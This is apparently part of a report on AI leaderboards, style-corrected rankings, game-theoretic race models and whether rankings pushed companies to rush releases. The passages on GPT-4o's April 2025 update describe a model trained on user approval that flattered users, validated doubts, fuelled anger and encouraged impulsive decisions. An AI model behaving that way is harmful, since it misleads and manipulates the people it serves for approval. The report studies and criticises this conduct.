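| Date in 2024 | Entry | Kind of release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Experimental | In first place until mid-August, with 1,297 points |
| 8 August | GPT-4o | Product update | Took first place in mid-August, with 1,314 points |
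| 27 August | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Experimental | Tied for second on 28 August |
| 14 November | Gemini | Experimental | Took first place |
| 20 November | GPT-4o | Product update | Took first place for a day |
| 21 November | Gemini | Experimental | Retook first place |

Google's two August versions are 26 days apart, too short a time to build a new model from scratch, though Google could have had several in development at once. Experimental versions let Google compete for first place without changing the Gemini model that most of its customers used.

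OpenAI's August entry was already in ChatGPT when the Arena result came out, and a similar model became available to developers that day. Developers could use the current ChatGPT version under the name chatgpt-4o-latest. Willison considered it risky to build software using that name because the model behind it tended to change without warning.

OpenAI had a developer version of GPT-4o dated 6 August and a ChatGPT version dated two days later. On 28 August, the ChatGPT version ranked first on Arena, while the developer version ranked seventh, below the original GPT-4o from May. The gap was probably due to differences in post-training.

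The August update may also have made GPT-4o more capable. Arena's operators reported that it scored more than 30 points higher than the May version on coding prompts. But those scores also came from votes, so they don't show how much more of the code was correct.

### What style control corrects

Arena's operators began correcting for style in the same month. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) sets out to explain why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and Claude so low. Style control adds four features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model: length, headings, bold text and lists. The prediction becomes:

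P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two AI models. Each z is the difference between their answers on one style feature, and each γ is that feature's weight, estimated from the votes. Fitting estimates the strengths and weights together, so a model gets less credit for votes that its longer answers would explain.

LMSYS takes the difference between two answers on each feature, such as length, and divides it by the sum of their values. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens then differ by about 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, even though the gap is 20 tokens both times. LMSYS then puts the features on a common scale so that readers can compare their weights.

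Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If two answers are otherwise equal, one that is longer by one unit on the common scale should win 56% of the votes. That is equivalent to about 43 Arena points, more than the gap between first and tenth place on the text table in November 2026. One more unit of lists, headings or bold text is equivalent to only 3 to 5 points.

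The correction moved GPT-4o mini from sixth place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from sixth to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. But the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o stayed first, and both experimental Gemini models stayed second. So length and formatting don't explain the August exchange between OpenAI and Google, although other aspects of style, such as a friendlier tone, still could.

Style control can also correct too much. A model that works through a problem step by step will write a longer answer, and the answer may also be better. LMSYS acknowledges that its method can't fully separate the effect of style from the effect of quality because it only observes the votes, and says it would like to run randomised trials.

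### Later measurements of length, formatting and flattery

In 2025 Arena extended its correction to cover emojis and tone, using an AI model to sort answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a lead of 100 Arena points. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to make fun of them. After the change, Grok 3 and the vote-tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the drier Claude 3.7 rose. This analysis is also observational, so voters may partly be responding to something else that tends to accompany enthusiasm.

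The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), from the data company Scale AI, found that voters on the company's own site strongly preferred longer answers. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of comparisons, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Voters also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought. Correcting for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

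Scale AI also compared Claude models with and without extended thinking, a setting that gives a model more time to reason before it answers. The thinking versions did better on difficult prompts, but such prompts were too rare to give them a clear advantage overall. Most prompts needed no more than school or undergraduate knowledge. Making a model better at hard problems may therefore win few votes, while changing how it answers easy questions affects nearly every comparison.

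Liu (2026) tried to predict the winners of 98,000 Arena battles from 11 style features, without using the meaning of the answers. The prediction ranked a random winning case above a random losing case 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For models of similar strength the figure fell to 58.5%, and length mattered much less than paragraphs and bullet points.

Liu overstates the effect of formatting in concluding that it decides the winner when two models are evenly matched, because a figure of 58.5% leaves most of the result unexplained. But a small advantage in style could still matter a lot on a leaderboard where a few points separate the top models.

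The evidence on flattery is less clear. Liu's flattery score had no significant effect on which model won. Arena measured enthusiasm, but an answer can be enthusiastic without flattering the user. A single comparison may also be a poor test, because people might enjoy flattery most over many conversations with the same chatbot.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-4o

The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes a shift at OpenAI towards training on users' feedback. The full article, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, cites people who worked on GPT-4o. They said ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on the users' choices. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

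Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. But one that OpenAI entered anonymously on Arena did far better than expected. GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024 and reached first place on Arena with record scores. This account is the most direct evidence that a company raised a model's votes faster than its measured ability, though it comes from unnamed sources and the article gives no test scores.

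Some employees had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. Engineers kept relying on them in later updates because GPT-4o was so successful with users, according to the same sources. OpenAI followed Arena closely, but it also tracked how much GPT-4o increased ChatGPT's daily users, and executives presented those figures at staff meetings. The company would have had a commercial reason to continue even without a public ranking.

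### The April 2025 rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

In a longer account in May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

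Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, report that OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update and kept the few that did best on intelligence and safety tests. They then tried these on some of ChatGPT's users, who preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway because the user tests were positive. The company had no test for sycophancy that could have blocked the launch. By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later admitted that this version was also too sycophantic.

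In its two explanations, OpenAI blamed feedback from ChatGPT users and didn't mention Arena. The Journal's sources establish that OpenAI watched Arena and that an earlier model did well there after similar training. The Arena result plausibly encouraged OpenAI to keep training this way, but that is an inference. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI made or released the April update to improve its rank, and the higher rate at which users returned each day would have been reason enough.

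Demand for an agreeable chatbot continued after the incident. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less effusive GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained about its colder tone, and Altman restored the old model for paying subscribers. In a memo that December, he again asked for better use of user signals and named first place on Arena as an example of a goal.

Quick updates can also reach the public with less scrutiny than new models. OpenAI expected the April update to be fairly subtle, so it didn't announce it in advance, and it included too little about the changes in its release notes. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly checked for harm by malicious users, and personality problems were not formal grounds for delay. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat such problems as reasons to stop a launch, even when user tests look good, and to offer some updates to volunteers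 first. Both measures would slow the release of updates that raise user approval.

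## Theory and experiments on showing rivals their positions

A public leaderboard shows each company how far its released models are ahead of or behind its rivals'. A company may hurry if it sees a rival just ahead, or take its time if no rival is close. Researchers have studied both reactions with mathematical models of technology races and with contests in which only some participants could see a live ranking.

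### A race in which careful teams fall behind

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest x − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone. When µ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

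A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 after a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The answer depends on what the teams know:

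- If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, each chooses s = µ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so the least capable teams take the most risk.
- If every team knows every capability, the winner's safety is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second-best team.

When a formula gives more than 1, the team takes every precaution.

The formula for public capabilities comes from the second-best team's choice. To overtake a leader with safety s and a lead of Δ, that team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. These are equal when s = Δ/e, so if the leader were more careful than that, the second-best team would gain by overtaking it. With e = 1, the winner's AI has a 90% chance of causing a disaster if the lead is 0.1, and no chance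 if the lead is 1 or more.

The table applies the formulas to a race between two teams and gives the chance of a disaster.

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell when cutting corners would benefit it. When teams know only their own capabilities, weak teams take the risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When all capabilities are public, two strong teams will also take risks if their capabilities are close. For large µ, closely matched pairs are more common than pairs of weak teams, which is why the last column falls more slowly as µ rises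 from 2 to 4.

AI companies already know a good deal about their own models, so the relevant comparison for leaderboards is between the last two columns. Publishing everyone's capability raises the risk in three rows, lowers it in one and makes no difference in another. Armstrong and colleagues say in their summary that danger rises as teams learn more about each other, but in their model this is guaranteed only at full enmity, and they discuss the exception. The effect also depends on the number of teams. With five teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is about 67% whether or not teams can see their rivals' capabilities.

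### When information makes a race safer

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, then:

P(state 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

This formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model. The number m, called decisiveness, determines how much a small lead raises a state's chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52.5% chance when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20.

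Publishing capabilities now makes states compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but makes them cut back on safety to win if they turn out to be close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that publishing raises the overall risk only when the race is highly decisive. In their worked example, with an enmity of 0.9, it raises the risk when m is above 6 and lowers it below that. Even in a highly decisive race, the harm can be small. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which describe the limit of infinite m, give a risk of about 49% at this example's values whether capabilities are public or private.

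It's hard to say how decisive an AI leaderboard is. A one-point lead can bring the same headline as a 50-point lead, which makes the contest for rank more decisive than the contest for customers. But noise in the votes makes the contest for rank less decisive. Collecting more votes would make the ranking more accurate but also more decisive, which in this model usually makes a race more dangerous.

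Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed publicly that the United States was slightly behind. The Americans sped up their own programme and launched a satellite about four months later. In the missile race, the danger came from poor information. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about mass production, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had only four. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases can't test it. But the missile race shows how a competitor can rush because it overestimates a rival, a mistake that a leaderboard could correct.

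In most of their analysis, only the winner's technology can cause a disaster, but they also consider races in which the loser's can. In those races, each state takes fewer precautions, because its own care protects it from only part of the danger. This second case fits commercial AI better, since the company in second place also releases its model.

A rival that is far behind can still be dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a theoretical analysis of when states deploy risky technologies, finds that a moderately hostile state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in the same analysis, a larger gap raises the risk when hostility is high.

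Rivals may also need to see each other's progress to slow down together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace if they can hide their capabilities. Leaderboards would help only a little, because they show released models and not the stronger ones that a rival may be using internally. In Gan's own model, AI companies slow down if they publish all their research findings at once, since nobody can then get ahead. Publishing ranks is very different, because it shows a company that it is behind without helping it catch up.

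All these models concern catastrophes, military power or the lead in a whole industry, which are much larger stakes than a leaderboard position. Their percentages therefore don't measure the danger of a rushed chatbot release, but their reasoning about who has a motive to cut corners still applies.

### Contests with and without a live ranking

Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, used Kaggle, a website that hosts data prediction contests, to test the effect of a leaderboard. They randomly assigned 220 students to 44 contests of five people each, and gave a randomly chosen half of the contests a live leaderboard. The students had ten days to estimate a mathematical function, could make up to ten submissions a day, and competed for a $50 gift card.

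Contests with a leaderboard received about 39 submissions on average, compared with about 8 for contests without one. The best score was also higher with a leaderboard. Slightly more students took part in the leaderboard contests, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and after adjusting for it, the leaderboard still added about 27 submissions.

Rank probably explains only part of this very large effect. The students in the contests without a leaderboard received no feedback, so they may have stopped because they couldn't tell whether their new attempts were better.

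Lemus and Marshall also estimated the effect of seeing one's rank separately from the effect of getting feedback on one's own scores. They studied 57 large Kaggle contests, which had an average of 894 teams and a prize of $30,489. Because all of these contests had leaderboards, they used the records to estimate what a submission costs a team and how much scores vary, then simulated the same contests with each team seeing only its own scores. In the simulations, the leaderboard raised the number of submissions by 21%, with stronger teams accounting for the increase, and raised the best score by 1.7%. In about a fifth of the contests, the best score was lower with a leaderboard.

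When a team in these contests noticeably raised the leading score, total submissions fell by about 2%, but submissions from teams that finished in the top ten rose by about 5%. This difference may be partly circular, because teams that kept submitting were more likely to finish in the top ten. In general, teams were more likely to quit the further they fell behind the leader, but this tendency almost disappeared among teams whose best scores put them in the top quarter.

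#### Why close rivals keep trying

Gross (2017), in *Performance Feedback in Competitive Product Development*, found a similar pattern in 4,294 online logo design contests. The average contest attracted 37 designers and paid the winner $295. Clients could rate designs from one to five stars during the contest, and designers could see their own ratings and the distribution of their competitors' ratings. Among designers whose first rating was one star, 69.5% submitted no more designs, while 61.2% of those who received four or five stars submitted at least one more.

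Gross also estimated each designer's chance of winning at the time of the first rating. Designers were least likely to quit when that chance was near 50% and most likely to quit when it was near 0% or 100%. Another design is worth the work only if it changes who wins, which is more likely in an even contest than when a designer is far behind or far ahead.

A live ranking shows competitors how their own work rates and how everyone else's does. Knowing their own ratings helped the designers in Gross's study improve. Among those whose first design earned one star, 51% got a higher rating for their second if they had already seen the first rating, compared with 26% if they hadn't. But seeing strong competition drove some good designers away. In Gross's simulations, designers produced more work, and more top-rated work, when they could see only their own ratings. AI companies can already learn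 how good their models are from private testing, so a public rank mainly adds information about rivals.

#### A leaderboard that reduced effort

*Public Leaderboard Feedback in Innovation Contests* (Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment that isolated the effect of seeing the leading score. In the experiment, 96 students played contests in pairs. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay $1 to draw a random number that stood for the quality of an invention, and the player with the best draw at the end won $10. Every student played eight contests in which players saw only their own scores and eight in which they also saw the leading score.

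Showing the leading score reduced the average number of draws per contest from 8.50 to 7.54, and the quality of the winning invention from 22.87 to 21.47. Leaders accounted for most of the change. In the sixth round, when the leading score was 15 or less, 60% of leaders who couldn't see that they were ahead paid for another draw, compared with 36% of those who could. Followers' behavior changed much less, and they usually kept trying.

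The leaderboard raised effort on Kaggle but lowered it in the laboratory, and the number of competitors may explain the difference. A player with a high score can often stop safely against one opponent, but among hundreds of teams somebody is likely to overtake the leader. Lemus and Marshall also find that leaderboards increase submissions more when the strongest teams' scores vary widely and when a submission costs more relative to the prize. Launching an AI model is expensive and first place changes often, so competition between AI companies seems closer to the Kaggle contests in which leaderboards had the largest effects.

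In *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2026) work out which contest design gets the most effort out of competitors. The organiser gives no feedback at first, so that everyone keeps working, and later reveals each success immediately. The theory therefore doesn't suggest that a permanent live ranking gets the most effort.

A Kaggle submission is like a model release in that a team must submit something to be ranked. But a careless submission harms nobody, and the team can submit a better one the next day. The experiments are therefore evidence about how often competitors try for first place, but they don't measure how much testing a company would skip to get there.

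### The shrinking gaps between AI models

If visible ranks put the most pressure on close rivals, the pressure should grow as more companies approach the lead. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses a theoretical game and Arena's past rankings to examine whether AI models have moved closer together.

In the game, each developer divides its investment among capabilities such as coding, mathematics and science. Its payoff is:

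payoff = average chance of beating a rival's model − cost of investment

The average covers all rivals and capabilities, with more weight on the capabilities that matter more in the evaluation. If all developers turn investment into capability in the same way, the game has an equilibrium in which their models have the same strengths and weaknesses. Developers may specialise if they are better at improving different capabilities. The gaps between developers shrink to zero over time if extra investment brings ever smaller gains and improvements keep closing at least some fixed fraction of the remaining gaps.

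Developers in this game care about their win rates, not their ranks. One more Arena point is worth almost the same to a company whether it moves the company from second place to first or only extends its lead, so the game has no special reward for first place. It explains why companies would invest to catch up, but it does not model release dates.

#### How quickly developers catch up

Raman and colleagues collected Arena scores in eight categories of prompts for 422 models from 59 organisations, from March 2024 to September 2026. For each new release, they compared how much the developer improved in a category with how far it had trailed the best rival. They adjusted for each developer's usual rate of improvement in that category and for progress across the industry.

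The catch-up coefficient was 0.48, so a developer that had been 10 points further behind improved by 4.8 points more. Twelve developers had enough releases for the analysis, and the coefficient was positive for ten of them. The standard error was about 0.12, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.71.

Luck can also produce a positive coefficient, because a model that scores low in a category by chance will usually be followed by one that scores higher. Raman and colleagues checked for this and concluded that noise alone doesn't explain the result. They also found that developers improved most in categories where they were weak, rather than where a rival was unusually strong. This is some evidence against the idea that companies mainly react to whoever is above them, since a company that tests its own models would find its weaknesses without a leaderboard.

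#### A crowded frontier

Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between first and tenth place fell by 53%, averaged over the categories. The gap to 20th place fell by 61% and the gap to 50th by 66%. This can't all be due to companies listing several similar models, because the number of different developers within 100 points of the leader also grew 2.4-fold. Some of it may be due to the growth of the table. Tenth place out of 400 models will usually be closer to the top than tenth place out of 100, even if the models are no more alike.

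Developers have kept some of their strengths. Relative to their overall level, Google and Meta do better in creative writing and long conversations than in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI and Anthropic form a separate group. Raman and colleagues looked at 104 combinations of developer and category. In 29 of them, the developer was either above its expected score in every quarter or below it in every quarter. A company that can't lead the overall table may therefore still have a good chance of coming first in a category that suits it.

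Customers have also spread their use across more developers and models. Raman and colleagues used 620 days of data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, and found that the effective number of developers grew 2.7-fold and the effective number of models 2.4-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. The effective number is 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares, so two developers with equal shares count as 2, while two with shares of 90% and 10% count as 1.2.

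Models within 150 Arena points of the leader handled 70% of the traffic in the study. This is a wide band, since the leader would win about 70% of votes against a model 150 points behind. Customers evidently want a good model, but they don't all move to the one in first place. This is weak evidence about customers elsewhere, because OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI use and software chooses the model for some of its traffic.

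Raman and colleagues say their results don't show that leaderboards cause models to converge. Competition and model development change together, so it's hard to separate cause from effect. Developers could also converge because they read the same research, buy similar chips and hire each other's staff. Whatever the cause, more companies are now close enough to the lead for one good release to put them in first place.

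### An example of releasing or waiting

A leaderboard can affect a company's decision by showing it how far it is ahead of or behind its rival, and by making first place more valuable. The following example separates these two effects.

Two companies each have a model on a leaderboard. Each also has a new model that would score 10 points higher but still needs a month of safety testing. Both must decide at the same time whether to release the new model now or finish the tests. The company in first place this month gains a prize of V = 100, and a company that releases early suffers expected damage of C = 30 from flaws the tests would have found.

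If the companies can see that the gap is 25 points, both wait, because an early release can't change the order. If they can see that the gap is 5 points, no pair of fixed choices is stable. When the leader waits, the follower wants to release early and overtake it. When the leader releases early, the follower can't win and prefers to wait, but then the leader didn't need to release. In equilibrium, each company therefore chooses at random. The follower releases early with probability C/V, or 30%, and the leader with probability 1 − C/V, or 70%, so there is one early release on average.

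Suppose neither company can see who leads or by how much, and both know only that gaps of 5 and 25 points are equally likely. An early release decides who comes first only if the gap is 5 points and the company is either behind a rival that waits or ahead of a rival that releases early. The chance of this is one in four, whatever the rival does. So both companies release early if V/4 is greater than C, and otherwise both wait.

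The table gives the average number of early releases, out of a possible two, for several prizes and costs.

| Prize (V) | Cost (C) | Hidden gap | Visible gap of 5 points | Visible gap of 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 20 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Showing companies the gap between them can either cause or prevent early releases. With a prize of 100 and a cost of 30, showing the gap makes close rivals release early instead of waiting. With a cost of 20, it prevents early releases, because companies that can't see the gap release early in case it is small.

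Suppose ordinary competition for customers makes first place worth 40, and publicity from the leaderboard raises this to 100. Without the leaderboard, neither company releases early at any cost in the table. With it, close rivals average one early release at every cost. Seeing the gap is enough to cause this when the cost is 20 or 30, even if the prize stays at 40, but when the cost is 50, the prize must also rise to 100.

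Narrower gaps lead to more early releases whether or not companies can see the gap. If every gap were 5 points, an early release would decide first place half the time for companies that can't see the gap. With a prize of 100 and a cost of 30, both companies would then release early instead of waiting. For companies that can see the gap, the average number of early releases would rise from 0.5 to 1.

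The results depend heavily on the assumption that only first place has value. If second place were worth 80 and first place 100, no company would give up 30 to gain the extra 20. The results also assume that the leader can't respond at once to a rival's release. If it could, it would take back first place, so the follower would gain nothing by releasing early and both would wait. The 10-point improvement determines which gaps count as close, and noise in the votes would blur that boundary.

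The example also assumes that the company pays for all the damage it causes. If users bore two thirds of the damage, a company might release early for a prize of 100 even though the total damage was 150, because its own share would be only 50. Gan's model includes this problem on a much larger scale, with three AI companies that share the risk of a catastrophe. When they race, they get through a dangerous period of development in 18 months. A common rule on how much computing power they put into research would extend it to 69 months. Gan estimates that the contest for commercial leadership accounts for 65% of the extra risk from racing if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and for 44% if that chance is 25%. The rest comes from each company bearing only part of the danger. Both chances of catastrophe are assumptions. The prize in the model is commercial leadership as a whole,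 so the estimates can't show how much of the pressure comes from rankings.

The least realistic assumption is probably that companies know nothing about the gap without a leaderboard. Any of them can buy access to a competitor's model and test it. A leaderboard also doesn't show what a competitor is about to release, which is what a company most needs to know when choosing a launch date. For large AI developers, a public ranking therefore probably increases what they can gain from being first more than it increases what they know about each other.

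## Whether rankings have moved release dates

Companies keep their launch schedules secret, so evidence on whether rankings have led them to release models earlier than planned comes mostly from leaked memos, unnamed employees and the order in which rivals launched. The best-documented case is GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025 after Google took first place on Arena.

### GPT-5.2 and the code red memo

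| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November | OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 |
| 18 November | Google releases Gemini 3, which takes first place on Arena |
| 1 December | Sam Altman declares a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff |
| 5 December | The Verge reports that OpenAI has moved GPT-5.2 forward to 9 December |
| 11 December | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 |

Gemini 3 was the first model to pass 1,500 points on Arena, according to Invezz (2025). In a memo first reported by The Information, Altman called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising and AI agents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) cites people who knew of the memo.

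TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert* lists the memo's priorities. Altman wanted ChatGPT to be more personal, faster, more reliable and less likely to refuse harmless questions. He also wanted better image generation and model behaviour that would win public rankings such as Arena's. Winning a ranking was therefore one of several explicit goals at OpenAI ten days before the launch, but it concerned the model's behaviour rather than its release date.

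Sources told The Verge that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but brought it forward because of pressure from competitors. If the original date was 31 December, the latest possible, the model came out 20 days early. The true figure is probably under two weeks, because companies seldom launch products in the last week of the year. According to TMTPost, OpenAI's planned dates also shift often because of development problems, server capacity or rivals' announcements.

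According to the Wall Street Journal article that described GPT-4o's training, some employees asked for more time to improve the model, and executives overruled them. This is the strongest sign that OpenAI preferred an earlier release to a better model. The request was about improving the model, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI cut its safety tests short.

OpenAI's executives denied rushing GPT-5.2. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) also reports that business customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have finished a version before the code red memo. In Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025), executives say they had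 worked on the model for many months and had several releases in development at once.

This evidence shows that OpenAI didn't build GPT-5.2 in response to Gemini 3, but OpenAI may still have moved the release date because of it. A company can bring a launch forward only if it has a nearly finished model. Simo may also be right that the memo didn't set the date. The memo already promised a new reasoning model for the following week, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI could therefore have changed its plans before the memo, in the two weeks after Gemini 3's launch.

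It's less clear how finished GPT-5.2 was. Kahn, citing The Information, gives its internal code name as Garlic, and the day before the launch Altman posted a video of himself cooking with a lot of garlic. But according to TMTPost's summary of The Information's earlier reporting, Garlic was a separate model that needed further training, testing and safety evaluations at the start of December. If Garlic became GPT-5.2, either OpenAI completed those steps in under two weeks or the summary was wrong about how much work remained.

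OpenAI had good reasons to hurry besides the ranking. Gemini's monthly users had grown from 450 million in July to 650 million in October, before Gemini 3 came out. According to Goldman, OpenAI was also counting on raising another $100 billion. The code red itself was less unusual than it sounded. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, says in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had used code reds before to focus staff on one goal.

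The early launch did not put OpenAI back in first place on Arena for long, if at all. Gemini 3 Pro was first on the text table at the end of both December and January. OpenAI instead featured GDPval, its own test of professional tasks, on which GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, compared with 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Competition with Google probably brought the release of GPT-5.2 forward by a week or two. Arena may have added to the pressure by giving Google a widely quoted win, but OpenAI would have wanted to respond to a popular rival product anyway.

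### Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5

Moonshot's Kimi K3 entered the Artificial Analysis index in third place on 16 July 2026. A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place. Taboga mentions speculation that American companies keep trained models in reserve and release them when a competitor catches up. He says the order of these launches fits that idea, but no public evidence confirms it.

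Anthropic can't have developed Claude Opus 5 in a few days, so Kimi K3's release could have moved the launch only slightly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also still led the index, though by only one point after the July launches, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol closest behind. Anthropic might have wanted to protect its lead, but Kimi K3 was not the main threat to it.

Price is a better reason for Anthropic to worry about Kimi K3. Kimi K3 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, but Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens and Anthropic charged $25. Running the whole index cost $2,437 on Kimi K3 and $3,753 on Opus 4.8, so customers could get similar results for about a third less. Claude Opus 5 gave them a much better model at the same $25 price, half what Anthropic charged for Claude Fable 5. Price competition would have given Anthropic a reason to replace Opus 4.8 quickly even if nobody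 had ranked the models.

### Four companies in three days

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all launched models between 1 and 3 September 2026. The table shows the scores they published on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, as collected by Marie (2026) in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*.

| Date | Developer | Model | DeepSWE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 1 September | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% |
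| Wednesday 2 September | Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% |
| Wednesday 2 September | Meta | Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4% |
| Thursday 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% |

The cluster of launches was probably not a coincidence. If four companies each independently launched a model every six weeks on average, all four would launch within the same three days about once in 130 years. If each launched every three weeks, it would happen about once in eight years. Something probably affected several of them at once, but it needn't have been a ranking. According to IT之家, Altman told CNBC that everyone was speeding up and that the cluster was partly due to people returning from their summer holidays.

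The Chinese business newspaper 21世纪经济报道 reports in *GPT-6、Gemini、Muse密集迭代，大模型王座不再稳固* (2026) that Muse Spark 1.3 overtook Gemini 3.8 Flash on the Artificial Analysis index within hours, by 62 points to 59. But Gemini 3.8 Flash was a cheap model, at $3.75 per million output tokens, and Google could hardly have expected it to lead the index. It was Google's third Flash model in six weeks, and Muse Spark 1.3 was Meta's fourth Spark model in five months. Both companies were already releasing models so often that these launches need no special explanation.

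Meta's score also shows that a company can rank highly on this index with a version it hasn't released to everyone. Muse Spark 1.3 placed third with 62 points, using a setting that Meta offered only to partners. Its best setting open to everyone scored 61, the same as three competing models. The index therefore puts less pressure than Arena on a company to release its strongest version.

The companies did follow each other's announcements closely. Google took the Claude Opus 5 score in its table from Anthropic's announcement the day before. Marie also found that OpenAI's table repeated a row of Anthropic's comparison figures and added one from Google. So a company can revise its launch table within a day or two of a competitor's launch, but moving the launch itself is much harder.

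OpenAI launched its model on Thursday even though its DeepSWE score was lower than the one Meta had published the day before. Marie warns that the scores came from different test conditions, so their order in the table doesn't establish which model is better. But OpenAI evidently didn't need to lead this test to launch, and it had other scores to feature.

### Safety tests and late documentation

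Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental version on 25 March 2025, and it immediately ranked first on Arena. Google published the model card, a document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that it had already tested the model for safety and had held back the document because the release was experimental.

An experimental label therefore let Google take first place on Arena before outsiders could read about the model's safety tests. Arena didn't require a safety report for entry, so publishing it late didn't affect Google's ranking. But Google had other reasons to release early versions, such as getting feedback from developers. The three-week gap between the launch and the report shows that Google wrote up its tests too slowly or launched before the write-up was finished. It doesn't show that Google launched early because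 of Arena.

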